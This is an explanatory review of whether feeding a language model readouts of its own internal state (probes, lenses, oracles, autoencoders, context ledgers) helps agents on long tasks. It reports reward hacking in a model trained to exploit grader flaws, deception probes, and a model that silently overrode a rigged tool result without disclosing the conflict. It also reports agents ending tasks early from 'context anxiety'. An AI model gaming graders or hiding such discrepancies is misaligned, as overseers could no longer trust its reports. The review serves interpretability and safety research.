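# Self-knowledge readback channels: does showing a language model its own internal state improve its work on long tasks?

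## What it means to give a model a readout of its own state

A readback channel gives a language model information about its own state that it can use while it works. The information can be as simple as the amount of text in the model's context. It can also come from inside the network, such as a reading that suggests the current answer is wrong. Most people who build these channels intend them for agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps by calling tools, running commands and editing files. Whether the extra information makes an agent more capable, or at least more reliable, is a fairly new empirical question.

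A coding agent that has spent some hours repairing a large program has opened dozens of files, changed a few of them and run the tests many times, and the text of all this has piled up in its prompt. One fact that would help it decide what to do next is how much room the prompt has left, since old material has to be removed once it is full. The agent cannot reliably work this out on its own. *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers* (Xu, Li and Zhang, 2026) reports that when four models were asked to estimate the size of their own transcripts, all four were far off.

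The other fact is whether the code now works. The agent will find out when it next runs the tests, but the numbers its network computes as it works already contain a partial answer. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) collected 22,714 runs by two open-weight models and recorded those numbers. They then trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict a property from a network's internal numbers, to predict whether the code at a given moment would pass the benchmark's tests. The probes reached an AUROC of up to 0.83 with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and up to 0.73 with Laguna-XS.2. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random passing case above a random failing one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes trained on shuffled labels fell to 0.50, so the higher scores were not a result of the probes fitting noise.

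Probes also predicted, better than chance and up to about 25 steps ahead, how the code would fare after edits the agent had not yet made. Some of this may reflect how hard the task is, because a faint signal persisted 50 steps ahead, where foresight about a particular edit seems unlikely. Silva and colleagues also caution that they showed only that the information can be decoded, not that the agent uses it. Nothing in the agent's prompt mentions this information, so the question is whether the agent would finish more of its tasks if someone added it to the prompt, along with the space remaining.

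### What a model has access to already

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen. Each layer reads from this running list, called the residual stream, and adds an update to it. A model's "internal state" means its activations, the numbers it computes for each token at each layer. In the two models that Silva and colleagues studied, the residual stream held 2,048 numbers for every token at every layer. The model uses the last layer's numbers to compute a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, appends it to the text, and repeats the process for the next token.

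Attention lets a model use its past activations all the time, because at every layer the computation for a later token can draw on stored results from earlier ones. This has two limits. First, what a layer computed for one token can reach the layers above it when the model processes later tokens, but it reaches the layers below only insofar as it affected the token that the model produced. Second, the stored results are used to compute the next token and include no written description of the activations, such as a sentence stating that a certain neuron is highly active. Something has to write that description. A readout in the prompt avoids both limits because it enters as ordinary tokens at the bottom of the stack, where every layer can use it.

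Ordinary training does not close the gap either, because the text a model learns from contains no facts about that model's activations. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (Geiping, 2026) illustrates this with mixture-of-experts models. Many large models have this design, in which a router at each layer sends every token to a few of many sub-networks called experts. A model asked which of 256 experts its router ranked highest at layer 17 for the word "cat" can only guess, although the router ranked them a moment before.

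Using an internal state is easily confused with reporting on it. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) that a model computes in its own representational space by construction. It may therefore explain its own activations better than another model can, without introspecting in any psychological sense. Lindsey draws a similar distinction in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). Some techniques copy activations from one prompt into another so that the model spells out what they encode. Lindsey argues that these techniques use the model's access to its internal states but involve no awareness of them. In the stricter sense used in most of this literature, introspection is a report that depends causally on the state it describes and not only on the visible text.

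Privileged access is information a model has about itself that an outside observer of its text lacks. Li's *Introspective Interpretability* turns this into a test by requiring the model to explain itself better than a second model does. The second model has equal training and computing resources and access to the first one's inputs and outputs. A readback channel doesn't have to pass this test. Pasting a token count into a prompt involves no introspection, but it might still help.

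However it is delivered, text meant for the model has to fit into its context window. Anthropic's *Context windows* calls this the model's "working memory", as distinct from its training data, and gives its capacity as up to one million tokens. Instructions, messages, tool definitions, tool results, and the model's own output, including its reasoning, all count toward that limit, and an agent running in a loop adds more at every turn.

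The harness is the software around a model that builds its prompts, runs its tools and enforces its limits. It determines what stays in the prompt and tracks usage. Every response from Anthropic's service includes the number of tokens the request used, but that number goes to the software that made the request. The model receives it only if software adds it to a prompt.

### Two kinds of content, three routes

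Token counts are part of what one may call operational state, the facts about a run that the surrounding software tracks, such as tokens used, budget left and the age of each stored item. These facts are easy to collect and don't require access to the model's internals. Reading activations does require that access, along with an instrument to extract something legible from them. The instrument can be wrong, as a probe with an AUROC of 0.83 quite often is. Success with exact operational data is therefore weak evidence that a noisy reading of activations would help too, so the two bodies of evidence have to be kept separate.

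Either kind of content could reach the model by three routes. The harness can write a ledger into the prompt, an interpretability tool, which reads a network's internals, can return its output as text or numbers, or training can teach the model to report its state unaided. Five of the six possible pairings of content and route exist.

The ledger is the obvious choice for operational state. VISTA, built by Xu and colleagues, shows an agent a dashboard with the size and age of each item in its context and its remaining budget. Training can provide some of the same benefit. Xu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on tasks where a model manages its own context also made it better at recognising when that context needed attention, even without a dashboard. No interpretability tool exists for operational state, and nobody needs one, because the harness already holds the figures. When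 an agent calls a tool to get its token count, it is reading the harness's ledger.

Researchers have used all three routes to give models information about their activations. *PaaT* ("Probe as a Tool") covers two of them. In one, the system automatically injects a probe's reading into the agent's context; in the other, the agent calls the probe as a function when it chooses. The route evidently matters, because the same signal could raise the agent's compliance with harmful requests when the system injected it and lower compliance when the agent asked for it.

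A tool can return a readout in several forms. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the logit lens, which takes the model's final step, where its numbers are converted into words, and applies it to an earlier layer. This shows which tokens rank highest partway through the computation. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the model much less information, only a single score computed from its activations, and doesn't tell it what the score measures.

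The remaining option is to train the model to report its own state. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) fine-tunes a model to fill in the blank in sentences of the form "the activation of this neuron at the token 'hello' is ...". In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), Li and colleagues trained models to describe their own internal features. Geiping trained models to answer the question about experts.

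### Where the idea came from

The oldest source is proprioception, the body's sense of where its limbs are and how they are moving, which depends on dedicated receptors in the muscles. Roboticists get the equivalent from joint encoders and torque sensors. Some have also built machines that learn a predictive model of their own structure and keep recalibrating it against sensor data; Geiping cites Bongard, Zykov and Lipson (2006) and Kwiatkowski and Lipson (2019). Both approaches reflect an argument from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, that a system is more robust if it takes its internal states into account. The analogy to language models is only suggestive, because they do a great deal of useful work without any comparable sense of their own state, whereas a robot that cannot sense its joints will struggle to place its hand.

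The idea of training models to report on themselves has a different origin. Perez and Long (2023), in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, wanted evidence on whether AI systems have experiences or desires that would entitle them to moral consideration for their own sake. We can ask people about their experiences and desires, but a language model's answer is very weak evidence, because the model learned from human writing, which is full of sentences like "I am in pain", and human raters may later have rewarded it for affirming or denying such things.

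Perez and Long proposed training models on questions about themselves with checkable answers. Some concern abilities, such as whether the model knows the answer to a given question, whether it wrote a given passage, and what tools it can use. Others concern internal processes, such as whether it has a neuron for a certain feature, or which part of the input most influenced its answer. The trainers would leave some categories of question out of training and test the model on them afterward. If it did well on those too, we might begin to give weight to its answers about pain or desire, which nobody can check.

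They foresaw that a model could answer the training questions correctly without looking inward. It might have learned the answers from text about itself or similar models, or it might infer them from its own outputs, by writing at length on a topic and judging how well that went. Their countermeasures were to remove text that reveals the answers and to limit how much computation the model can do before it answers. They acknowledged that checking answers about internal processes would require better interpretability tools, and they were not confident the scheme would work.

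Later research adopted the proposal's method of using a verifiable fact about the model as the training target, though the proposal itself was not about getting more work out of a model. Geiping builds on this method and tightens the definition of what should count. The state must exist whether or not the model reports it, and someone with full access to the computation must be able to verify it. It must not be directly visible in the text. The report must also change when the state changes, even if the text stays the same.

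More practically, Li hopes that a model trained this way to reason about its own mechanisms could catch a likely hallucination or an unsafe plan and correct it before replying.

As an alternative to training, developers could give agents tools for querying the functioning of their own language model. Geiping notes in an appendix to the October 2026 paper that this option is available "but usually not implemented". He regards it as observation from outside, and compares it to a man known as IW, who lost the sense of his body's position and learned to move and walk again by watching his limbs.

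### Why long tasks are the test

A readout is of little use on a single short question, because the context window is nearly empty and no later step depends on the answer. A long task has many dependent steps, usually with tool calls, so an early mistake or a lost piece of information affects later steps.

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,184 failed runs by seven models in a command-line environment and marked the error that, in hindsight, decided each failure. At the median, that error came at step 7 of 27. By about step 12 the run was past the point from which any agent recovered, but the first visible sign of trouble appeared only around step 16. In one run, a GPT-5 agent had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, its command to change into the repository failed without printing anything. The agent assumed the command had worked and wrote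 every page of the site in the wrong directory, until at step 23 the version-control program reported that there was no repository there.

A readout of the activations could help during this stretch between an error and its first symptom, provided that the activations register the error at all. Runs can recover from mistakes, and 71% of the successful runs recovered from at least one. But the warning would have to come quickly, because the median gap between the decisive error and the point of no return was one step.

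However, Zhao and colleagues also attributed 57.9% of the decisive errors to information that the agent already had but ignored, forgot or misread. Before the point of no return, the agent responded to at least one error signal in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed ones. An agent that disregards an error message may also disregard a readout. Stronger models have since replaced the 2025 models in the study, so the percentages have probably changed, but the mechanism of the silent error does not depend on any particular model.

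A readout can also do more harm on longer tasks. A warning that is wrong one time in ten matters little on a single question, but over fifty steps it produces about five false alarms, any of which could lead an agent to change working code. Even correct information can do harm. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended tasks early when it sensed its context limit approaching, a habit some called "context anxiety", and that the engineers had to add context resets to the harness to deal with it.

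## Theoretical reasons to expect a benefit, or none

The most general argument for a benefit comes from control theory. A heater on a timer leaves a house cold in January and stuffy in April, while one with a thermostat works in both months because it responds to the gap between the current temperature and the target. Engineers call this a closed loop. An agent that runs tests and reads error messages already works in a closed loop, so this argument supports a readback channel only if information about the model's internal state adds something to that external feedback.

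Robots benefit from sensing their own state, mainly when outside signals are poor. Geiping cites walking robots that fall back on their joint sensors when vision becomes unreliable, and *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) notes that robots with learned self-models can use them to adapt and recover from damage. For a language model agent, the nearest equivalent to a poor outside signal is a silent error, such as the failed directory change that the GPT-5 agent took 21 steps to notice.

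Feedback can also make a system worse. A controller that reacts too strongly, or reacts to a noisy or outdated reading, overshoots its target and then swings back past it. *CyberCorrect* (2026) applies this idea to language models that correct their own answers. The model is the system under control, its errors are the disturbance, and the prompt that asks for a correction is the control input. The framework tracks final accuracy and how often corrections overshoot or oscillate. This is worth tracking because, in experiments in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models that revised the answers they judged wrong introduced more errors than they fixed over repeated rounds. They could not reliably recognise answers that were already right.

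### How a transformer loses track of a changing state

A more specific argument concerns the transformer, the network design behind most current language models. To track something that changes, such as the value of a variable in a program, a system has to compute each new state from the previous state and the latest input. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) points out that a transformer's layers pass their results only upward, so each update has to happen at a higher layer than the one before, and after enough updates the network runs out of layers.

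Problems can start well before that. Mozer and colleagues give the example of Fred, who takes a day off, packs his fishing pole and drives to the bank. Gemini 2.5 Flash first gave him footwear advice for a river bank, then answered that he was highly likely to find a cash machine there. In their account, the network settles on the river meaning only in its deeper layers, so its shallower layers still have the ambiguous word when it processes the next question. Newer models seldom make this mistake, but they have the same flow from shallower to deeper layers.

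The limit is less strict for some tracking problems, where many updates can be combined into one and the number of layers a transformer needs grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Mozer and colleagues credit this result to Merrill and Sabharwal. It proves that a solution exists but leaves open whether training will find it. Mozer and colleagues want new architectures that pass information back down to lower layers. They consider writing the state out as text a wasteful workaround, but a readback channel offers this kind of workaround to people who have to use existing transformers.

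A related argument is that the text preserves little of the model's computation. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B chooses each token from a vocabulary of 248,320, so one token can carry at most about 18 bits. To choose it, the model computes 2,048 numbers at each of 40 layers, or about 1.3 million bits at 16 bits each. Much of that is redundant, so the ratio exaggerates the loss. Still, the text doesn't show whether the model picked a token with 99% probability or barely preferred it to another. The model can recover some of this information later by attending to its stored activations. But in long tasks, a harness may replace old material with a summary, which also discards the stored activations for that material.

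### Self-monitoring in brains and networks

Neuroscience offers a looser argument for a benefit. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) hold in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that conscious access gives a system two functions: global availability, the capacity to select a piece of information and use it flexibly for any purpose, and self-monitoring, in which the system gathers information about itself and includes it in its reasoning. They hold that a brain needs self-monitoring to route information well, because it has to judge how likely its current state is to lead to the goal, detect its own errors, and model what it knows and doesn't know. One would want the same abilities in an agent that is 80 steps into a difficult repair.

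Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) explain in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* why a system needs a partly independent evaluation of its answers to detect its own errors. If it always gives the most probable answer and takes its confidence from the same probabilities, the answer it gives will always be the one with the highest confidence, so it can never identify that answer as wrong. A separate evaluation can, much as a person who fails to recall a name can still recognise that a suggested one is wrong.

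This supports self-monitoring in general more than it supports readback channels. Dehaene and Naccache interpret recent findings on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as preliminary signs that the model already monitors itself. Kumaran and colleagues found a separate evaluation of this kind in two open-weight models that nobody had trained for it. If a model already monitors itself, a text readout may only duplicate that monitoring.

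### Networks that learn to predict themselves

Learning to model itself might also improve a network that never reads its own predictions. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) tested this on small classifiers in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, which a Royal Society journal published in 2026. Alongside its main task, each network predicted the activations in one of its own hidden layers. The researchers added the squared error of that prediction to the ordinary classification loss and varied the weight it received.

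A network can reduce this extra error by predicting its activations better or by making them easier to predict. The networks became simpler on all three tasks, which used handwritten digits, small photographs and film reviews. Their final-layer weights clustered more tightly around zero. The real log canonical threshold, which estimates how many parameters a solution effectively uses, also fell, and it fell further when self-prediction counted for more in training.

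Accuracy mostly stayed the same or dropped slightly, with a small gain on the film reviews. When the researchers weighted self-prediction too heavily, the smallest digit classifiers failed to learn their main task. Premakumar and colleagues suggest that a simpler network is also easier for others to predict, which might help with cooperation, but they did not test that.

None of these networks received its own predictions as input, so the study provides little evidence about readback. It does matter for interpreting experiments that train models to report their states, because any improvement could come from the training rather than the reports. It is doubtful that the simplifying effect carries over to language models. Geiping looked for a related effect after training models to report on their experts and token probabilities, and found that probes could read the models' activations about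 as well as before.

### Why a readout contains nothing new

The main argument against a benefit comes from information theory. Let Y be what the agent would like to know, for instance whether its code is correct, let X be the network's activations, and let Z be a readout that some tool computes from X alone. The data-processing inequality then states that

I(Y; Z) ≤ I(Y; X)

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. No computation on the activations can make them more informative about the code than they already were. The network in turn computes its activations from the prompt, so apart from rounding differences they contain nothing that the prompt and the weights don't already determine.

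This argument mostly does not apply to operational state. The harness sets the agent's budget, and the agent cannot learn it from the prompt unless someone has put it there. Xu and colleagues prove, for a simplified model of a full context, that an agent needs such facts to free up space efficiently. So there is a theoretical reason to expect ledgers to help more than readings of activations.

Trained probes are a less obvious exception. Silva and colleagues trained theirs on test results that the coding model never trained on. A probe's reading adds no information about the current run, but it reflects what the probe learned from other runs about which activations go with failing code. If such a reading helps an agent, some of the benefit may come from the labelled data, and fine-tuning the model on the same data might have helped as much.

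For everything else, the inequality limits the benefit without ruling it out, because it assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. The product of two large primes determines both primes, for example, but a note listing them would still save a mathematician a great deal of work. A language model processes each token with a fixed number of layers, which may be too few to extract what its activations contain.

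In the 2023 paper *Learning to Reason and Memorize with Self-Notes*, Lanchantin, Toshniwal and colleagues gave GPT-2 programs and asked for the final value of a variable. One version of the model had learned to write down the variable's current value each time it changed, while reading the program. These notes add no information in the theorem's sense, because they follow from the program text. Yet on programs of 101 to 200 statements, longer than any in training, they raised accuracy from 24.4% to 85.0%.

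That result depended on the task and on when the model wrote its notes. A version that wrote out its working only at the end scored 11.6%, worse than with no notes, because it had to copy the program first and ran out of context. On another task, which involved chains of true-or-false variables, notes raised accuracy on the longer programs only from 71.3% to 75.2%. Unlike readback, the notes described the program rather than the network, and the model had trained on correct examples of them. A probe's reading is often wrong, and most agents have never trained on one.

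A model may not use the state even when it is in the text. Mozer and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Thinking to choose a number between 1 and 100 and to answer guesses with "higher", "lower" or "you got it". The model chose 42 in its reasoning, but answered "lower" when the user guessed 42.

So a readout of activations can help only where the activations contain useful information that the model doesn't use. Kumaran and colleagues looked for such information by having Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions, judge its own answers and then try again. The model accepted 68% of its wrong answers as correct. A probe on the activations at the line break just after the answer predicted which wrong answers the model would reject, with an AUROC of 0.958. The best prediction from the model's stated confidence and token probabilities reached 0.715.

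That high score mainly shows that the model's verdict had formed before anyone asked for it. Predicting which revisions of wrong answers would turn out right is a more relevant test, because the visible signals did no better than chance on it. The probe scored 0.614. The model does contain information that it doesn't express, but on this evidence an agent could not gain much from it.

### What an alarm is worth

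The simplest useful readout is an alarm that goes off when the last step looks wrong. Its value depends on five numbers. The agent makes an error at each step with probability e, and the alarm detects an error with probability d. The agent repairs a detected error with probability r. The alarm also goes off after a fraction f of correct steps, and a needless revision then does harm with probability q.

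An error survives unless the alarm detects it and the agent repairs it, which leaves e(1 − dr). A correct step goes bad if a false alarm leads to a harmful revision, which adds (1 − e)fq. The new error rate per step is

e(1 − dr) + (1 − e)fq

In a hypothetical task of 200 steps, an agent errs on 1% of steps. The alarm detects 80% of errors but also goes off after 5% of correct steps, and 2% of the resulting needless revisions do harm. The run fails if any error remains.

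| | Error rate per step | Runs that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 1.00% | 13% |
| Alarm, r = 0.5 | 0.70% | 25% |
| Alarm, r = 0.025 | 1.08% | 11% |

The same alarm nearly doubles the success rate of an agent that can repair half the errors it learns about, but slightly lowers the success rate of an agent that can repair only one in forty. The alarm helps if the agent can repair more than about 12% of the errors it learns about.

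An alarm this accurate would also be hard to achieve. If a probe's scores for good and bad steps follow normal distributions of equal width, the probe needs an AUROC of about 0.96 to detect 80% of errors at a 5% false-alarm rate. The best AUROC that Silva and colleagues reached on code was 0.83, which would detect only 38% of errors at the same false-alarm rate. Success would then rise only from 13% to 16%, even with r = 0.5.

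Because errors are rare, most alarms are false. Over the 200 steps, the better alarm goes off about 1.6 times for real errors and 10 times when there is no error. It can still be useful if needless checks do no harm. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that 22–35% of reasoning models' self-corrections began with a doubt about a step that had no visible error. These doubts were often misplaced, but they could expose mistakes that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. An agent that responds to an alarm by running a test, and edits only if the test fails, keeps q close to zero, so a false alarm mostly just uses extra tokens.

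An alarm's value also depends on how often the agent already succeeds. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) derives an equivalent condition for any extra model call. The call improves the success rate only if the share of failures it corrects exceeds the share of successes it corrupts multiplied by p/(1 − p), where p is the success rate before the call. This multiplier is 3 at a success rate of 75%, 19 at 95%, and 99 at the example's per-step rate of 99%.

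An agent needs a very low error rate per step to finish a long task. The lower that rate is, the fewer errors an alarm can catch, while false alarms remain about as frequent. Suppose the agent in the example errs on one step in a thousand. Without the alarm, 82% of its runs succeed. With the alarm, 79% succeed, even if every error it detects is repaired perfectly. As models improve, a readout that once helped could start to hurt unless its false-alarm rate falls too. *AMTFV* (2026) reports a system that corrected 18.4% of wrong mathematics answers and spoiled 2.8% of right ones. At those rates, the system raises accuracy only if more than about 13% of answers start out wrong.

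The alarm's designer also has the least control over the repair rate, r. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) treats detecting, locating and correcting an error as distinct abilities. An alarm alone helps only with detection, so a readout that also showed where the error was could be more useful than a more accurate one that did not. The paper also proposes that stronger models make deeper errors that resist correction. If that is true, r would fall along with e as models get stronger.

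Two assumptions behind the example are false in practice. The first is that every unrepaired error is fatal. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors by agents that used websites and desktop programs. The agents recovered from 725 without outside help, often within a few steps, though the share varied a good deal, and GPT-5 recovered from only 66 of 201 on web tasks. If half of the errors in the example resolved themselves, 37% of runs would succeed without the alarm and 45% with it at r = 0.5, a much smaller gain than before. An alarm could also interrupt an agent that was about to recover. Duan and colleagues conclude that outside help should go first to the errors an agent is unlikely to fix alone.

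The formula also wrongly assumes that errors are independent. Errors cluster in hard tasks, so more runs finish without any error than the formula predicts for the same average error rate. An alarm's mistakes probably cluster too. A probe that misclassifies one style of code will raise the same false alarm every time the agent writes in that style, so most of the harm from false alarms will be concentrated in a few runs.

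### What a fair test needs

These arguments show what an experiment should compare, but whether a given channel helps depends on rates that have to be measured.

A test of a readback channel needs an arm with no readout and an arm with a sham readout, which has the same form but false or shuffled content. Extra text in a prompt can change what a model does whether or not the text is informative. Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 of its own programs that already passed their tests, and it broke 28 of them. When the prompt also contained a helper text from another model, it broke 100. If a real readout beats a sham, its content matters, but the sham may itself have done harm. Only a comparison with the no-readout arm can show whether the agent would be better off without the channel.

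Another arm should give the agent a summary or warning that a model writes from the transcript alone. The agent's activations follow from the transcript, so a good enough reader could in principle produce the same warning. If the transcript summary helps as much as the activation readback, reading the activations added nothing, though a probe might still take less compute to produce the warning.

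The arms also need equal token budgets. An agent that rechecks its work after each of a dozen alarms does a dozen extra checks, which might have helped as much at random moments. Researchers should let the other arms spend the same number of tokens on rechecking or further reasoning. They should also record how many failures each arm turned into successes and how many successes it turned into failures, because the net change doesn't show either number.

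Finally, the tasks have to be long enough for errors to compound. In the favourable version of the example, the alarm reduces the error rate per step from 1% to 0.7%. An experimenter testing isolated steps would need about 14,600 of them in each arm to have the customary 80% chance of detecting that improvement. Over full runs of 200 steps, the same improvement raises the success rate from 13% to 25%, and about 190 runs per arm are enough to detect it. In the harmful version, the success rate falls from 13% to 11%. Detecting that drop takes more than 4,000 runs per arm, so an experiment of ordinary size could easily miss a channel that makes agents slightly worse.

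## How activations are turned into readable text or numbers, and how accurate the result is

A network's activations are easy to copy out of memory, but it is hard to turn a few thousand unlabeled numbers into something a language model can use. The tools range from a single weighted sum to a second language model that writes several paragraphs about one token. The more elaborate tools can express far more, but they take more compute and can produce fluent statements that are false.

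### Probes and sparse autoencoders

The simplest tool is the linear probe. It computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the activation for one token at one layer, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The function σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, so that p can serve as a probability. Training on labelled examples adjusts w and b until p is high for the positive cases and low for the negative ones.

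A linear probe outputs one number and takes very little compute. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, one of the two coding models that Silva and colleagues studied, each reading takes 2,048 multiplications, while the model performs about three billion per token. A harness could run hundreds of probes at every step without a noticeable delay.

Each property needs its own probe and labelled data, and a probe can respond to something that merely accompanied the property in training. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) cites probes by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues that separated deceptive from honest responses by Llama 3.3 70B with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999. Those probes also partly responded to scenarios that were only about deception, so they might repeatedly flag an agent that is editing a crime novel.

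A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each f is the strength of that feature in the current activation. Training favors a sum that closely matches the activation while nearly all the strengths are zero. Each feature is then labeled, usually by another language model, based on the texts that activate it most strongly. The output is a short list of labels with strengths, and producing it takes little more compute than running a probe.

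A sparse autoencoder can give wrong readings because its dictionary of features may lack the concept that matters, or because the features may be mislabeled. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) applied one to a model deliberately trained to exploit flaws in an automated grader (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). The autoencoder's features picked out individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the general idea of exploiting the grader.

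### The logit lens and the Jacobian lens

A lens turns activations into words without a labelling step. The logit lens decodes an earlier layer as if it were the last, which relies on both layers representing things in the same way. This is roughly true near the end of the network but false in early layers, where the resulting words are nonsense.

The Jacobian lens adds a translation step. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper on Anthropic's Claude models, introduces it. The starting point is to ask how a tiny change to one activation would change the last layer's activations, at the same token and at every later one. The answer is a matrix of sensitivities called a Jacobian. On any single prompt, this matrix mixes the activation's general effect with the peculiarities of that prompt, so the method averages it over token positions, over all later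 positions, and over a thousand varied prompts:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), for all t′ ≥ t

There is one such matrix for each layer. The reading is then

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J h))

J h estimates what the activation h would typically contribute to the last layer. The norm function rescales this estimate, the model's own matrix W_U converts the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one. If J is the identity matrix, which leaves h unchanged, the formula gives the logit lens.

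The lens outputs a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later. When Claude Opus 4.5 had to work out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at the top of the list in successively later layers, although the model wrote only the final answer. In examples that matter more for agents, the lens showed Claude Sonnet 4.5 registering a bug in code it was reading, and flagging suspicious search results as a prompt injection, which is text planted to hijack a model. These are single cases, so they don't show how often the lens would catch a bug or raise a false alarm.

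A full reading takes more computation than a probe because it scores the whole vocabulary. For a network the size of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, reading one layer takes about half a billion multiplications, a sixth of what the network uses to process the token. Reading all 40 layers would take several times as much computation as running the model. Tracking a handful of chosen words takes much less, because each word has its own direction and checking one direction takes no more work than a linear probe.

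The lens's output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few it shows only the next word. In its basic form, the lens covers only concepts that fit in a single token, which excludes most file names and error messages. Its output is also a list of words without grammar, so "loop" and "wrong" could mean that the loop is wrong or that the model has just ruled the loop out.

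### Does the model use the words that the lens finds?

A word on the list might be a by-product that the model never uses. To test this, the Jacobian lens paper changed the activations and checked whether the answer changed. The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" never names the animal, but the lens shows "spider" at the middle layers. The paper measured how strongly the activations pointed along the directions for "spider" and "ant", then swapped the two values and changed nothing else. The model's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

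Across 50 prompts of this kind, swapping in a random replacement from the same category produced the matching answer in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and in 54% on Haiku 4.5. The model apparently uses the animal to compute the answer, because swapping the animals took effect earlier than swapping the answers, by about 17% of the network's depth. If the direction for "spider" simply contained some of the direction for "8", both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

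The experimenters also built a representation of each hidden concept without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied it. Lens directions accounted for only 10–15% of the variance in these representations. Swapping that part changed the answer on 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the rest changed it on 28%, and on only 6% when the experimenters held the relevant lens directions at their original values.

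To test what depends on this part of the activations, the experimenters removed the ten most active lens directions at each token, across a band of layers, but kept those for any word the model was about to output. On the two-step questions, accuracy fell from near perfect to near zero at the strongest setting. Sonnet 4.5 also fell well below the smaller Haiku 4.5 on translation, summarisation, analogies and decoding simple ciphers. It still wrote fluently and did about as well as before on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage.

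Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. Text can apparently store intermediate results that the activations would otherwise have to hold. This indirectly supports readback, though the model was writing its own steps rather than reading a tool's output.

The paper calls this part of the activations a workspace, a term from a theory of consciousness in which a shared hub broadcasts selected information to many specialised processes in the brain. A sceptic can accept every result above and still argue that the method has found useful directions but no separate workspace. The lens picks directions for their average effect on the output, so pushing along them would be expected to change the output. There is one direction for every token in the vocabulary, which is more than the number of dimensions in the activations,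 so together they may span the entire space. The "workspace" is a limited region only because the paper counts combinations of a few directions at a time, usually no more than 25, a limit it describes as somewhat arbitrary. The paper also finds no clearly separate input processors and no recurrent loops, both of which are part of the theory's account of the brain.

The best reply is that the directions matter for some tasks and not for others. When the prompt contained a Spanish passage, swapping "Spanish" for "French" made the model identify the language as French and name Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish after the swap, even though "Spanish" was just as visible in the lens on that task. The lens's construction doesn't guarantee this result, so the difference is evidence that the model handles these tasks in different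 ways, but not evidence of a distinct component.

A readback channel works the same way whichever side is right. But in the spider experiment, the later layers already use the word "spider", so adding it to the prompt at that moment would give the model no new information. Adding it might help later, once the harness has replaced that stretch of context with a summary and the stored activations are gone.

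### Tools that write sentences

An activation oracle answers questions about activations, and is usually a copy of the model under study with extra training. As Anthropic describes the method, the user writes a question preceded by placeholder tokens, and the software adds the activations to the oracle's own first-layer activations at those placeholders. The oracle learns from activations for which the correct answer is known. In training, it describes instructions that the original model was following, such as to talk like a pirate, answers yes-or-no questions about the text, or reproduces the words before or after the point where the activation was taken.

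Oracles matched or beat the best earlier method on three of four tests of uncovering information hidden in a fine-tuned model. In one test, a model had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle could often name the word from the model's activations, even though it had been trained only on the original model, which had no secret word.

Each answer requires several passes through a full language model, so it takes more compute than producing the activation did. The oracle may also add its own inferences. For example, if the model represents several clues about a user but not the conclusion that the user is Irish, an oracle could draw that conclusion itself and report it as the model's belief. Simple rephrasings of the question also moved scores by up to 10% for oracles that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained with a fairly minimal recipe.

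Their main proposal, the natural language autoencoder, dispenses with the question. It consists of two language models. A verbaliser receives an activation h and writes an explanation z, and a reconstructor receives only z and tries to produce h again. Training minimises the average squared error

L = E ‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward the closer the reconstruction comes to the original. Both start from practice on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, because without that step the verbaliser produces nonsense. After the practice stage the pair recovers 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and after full training 60–80%.

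An explanation is typically a few short paragraphs, each on one theme. In one case, a user gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and asked it to use a code tool, which the experimenters had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 while reading the question, and those at the token where it gave its answer referred to something being incorrect. A separate method for tracing which features drive an output supported the finding that the model had worked out 491 while reading the question. An agent might benefit from being told that a tool's result disagrees with its own calculation.

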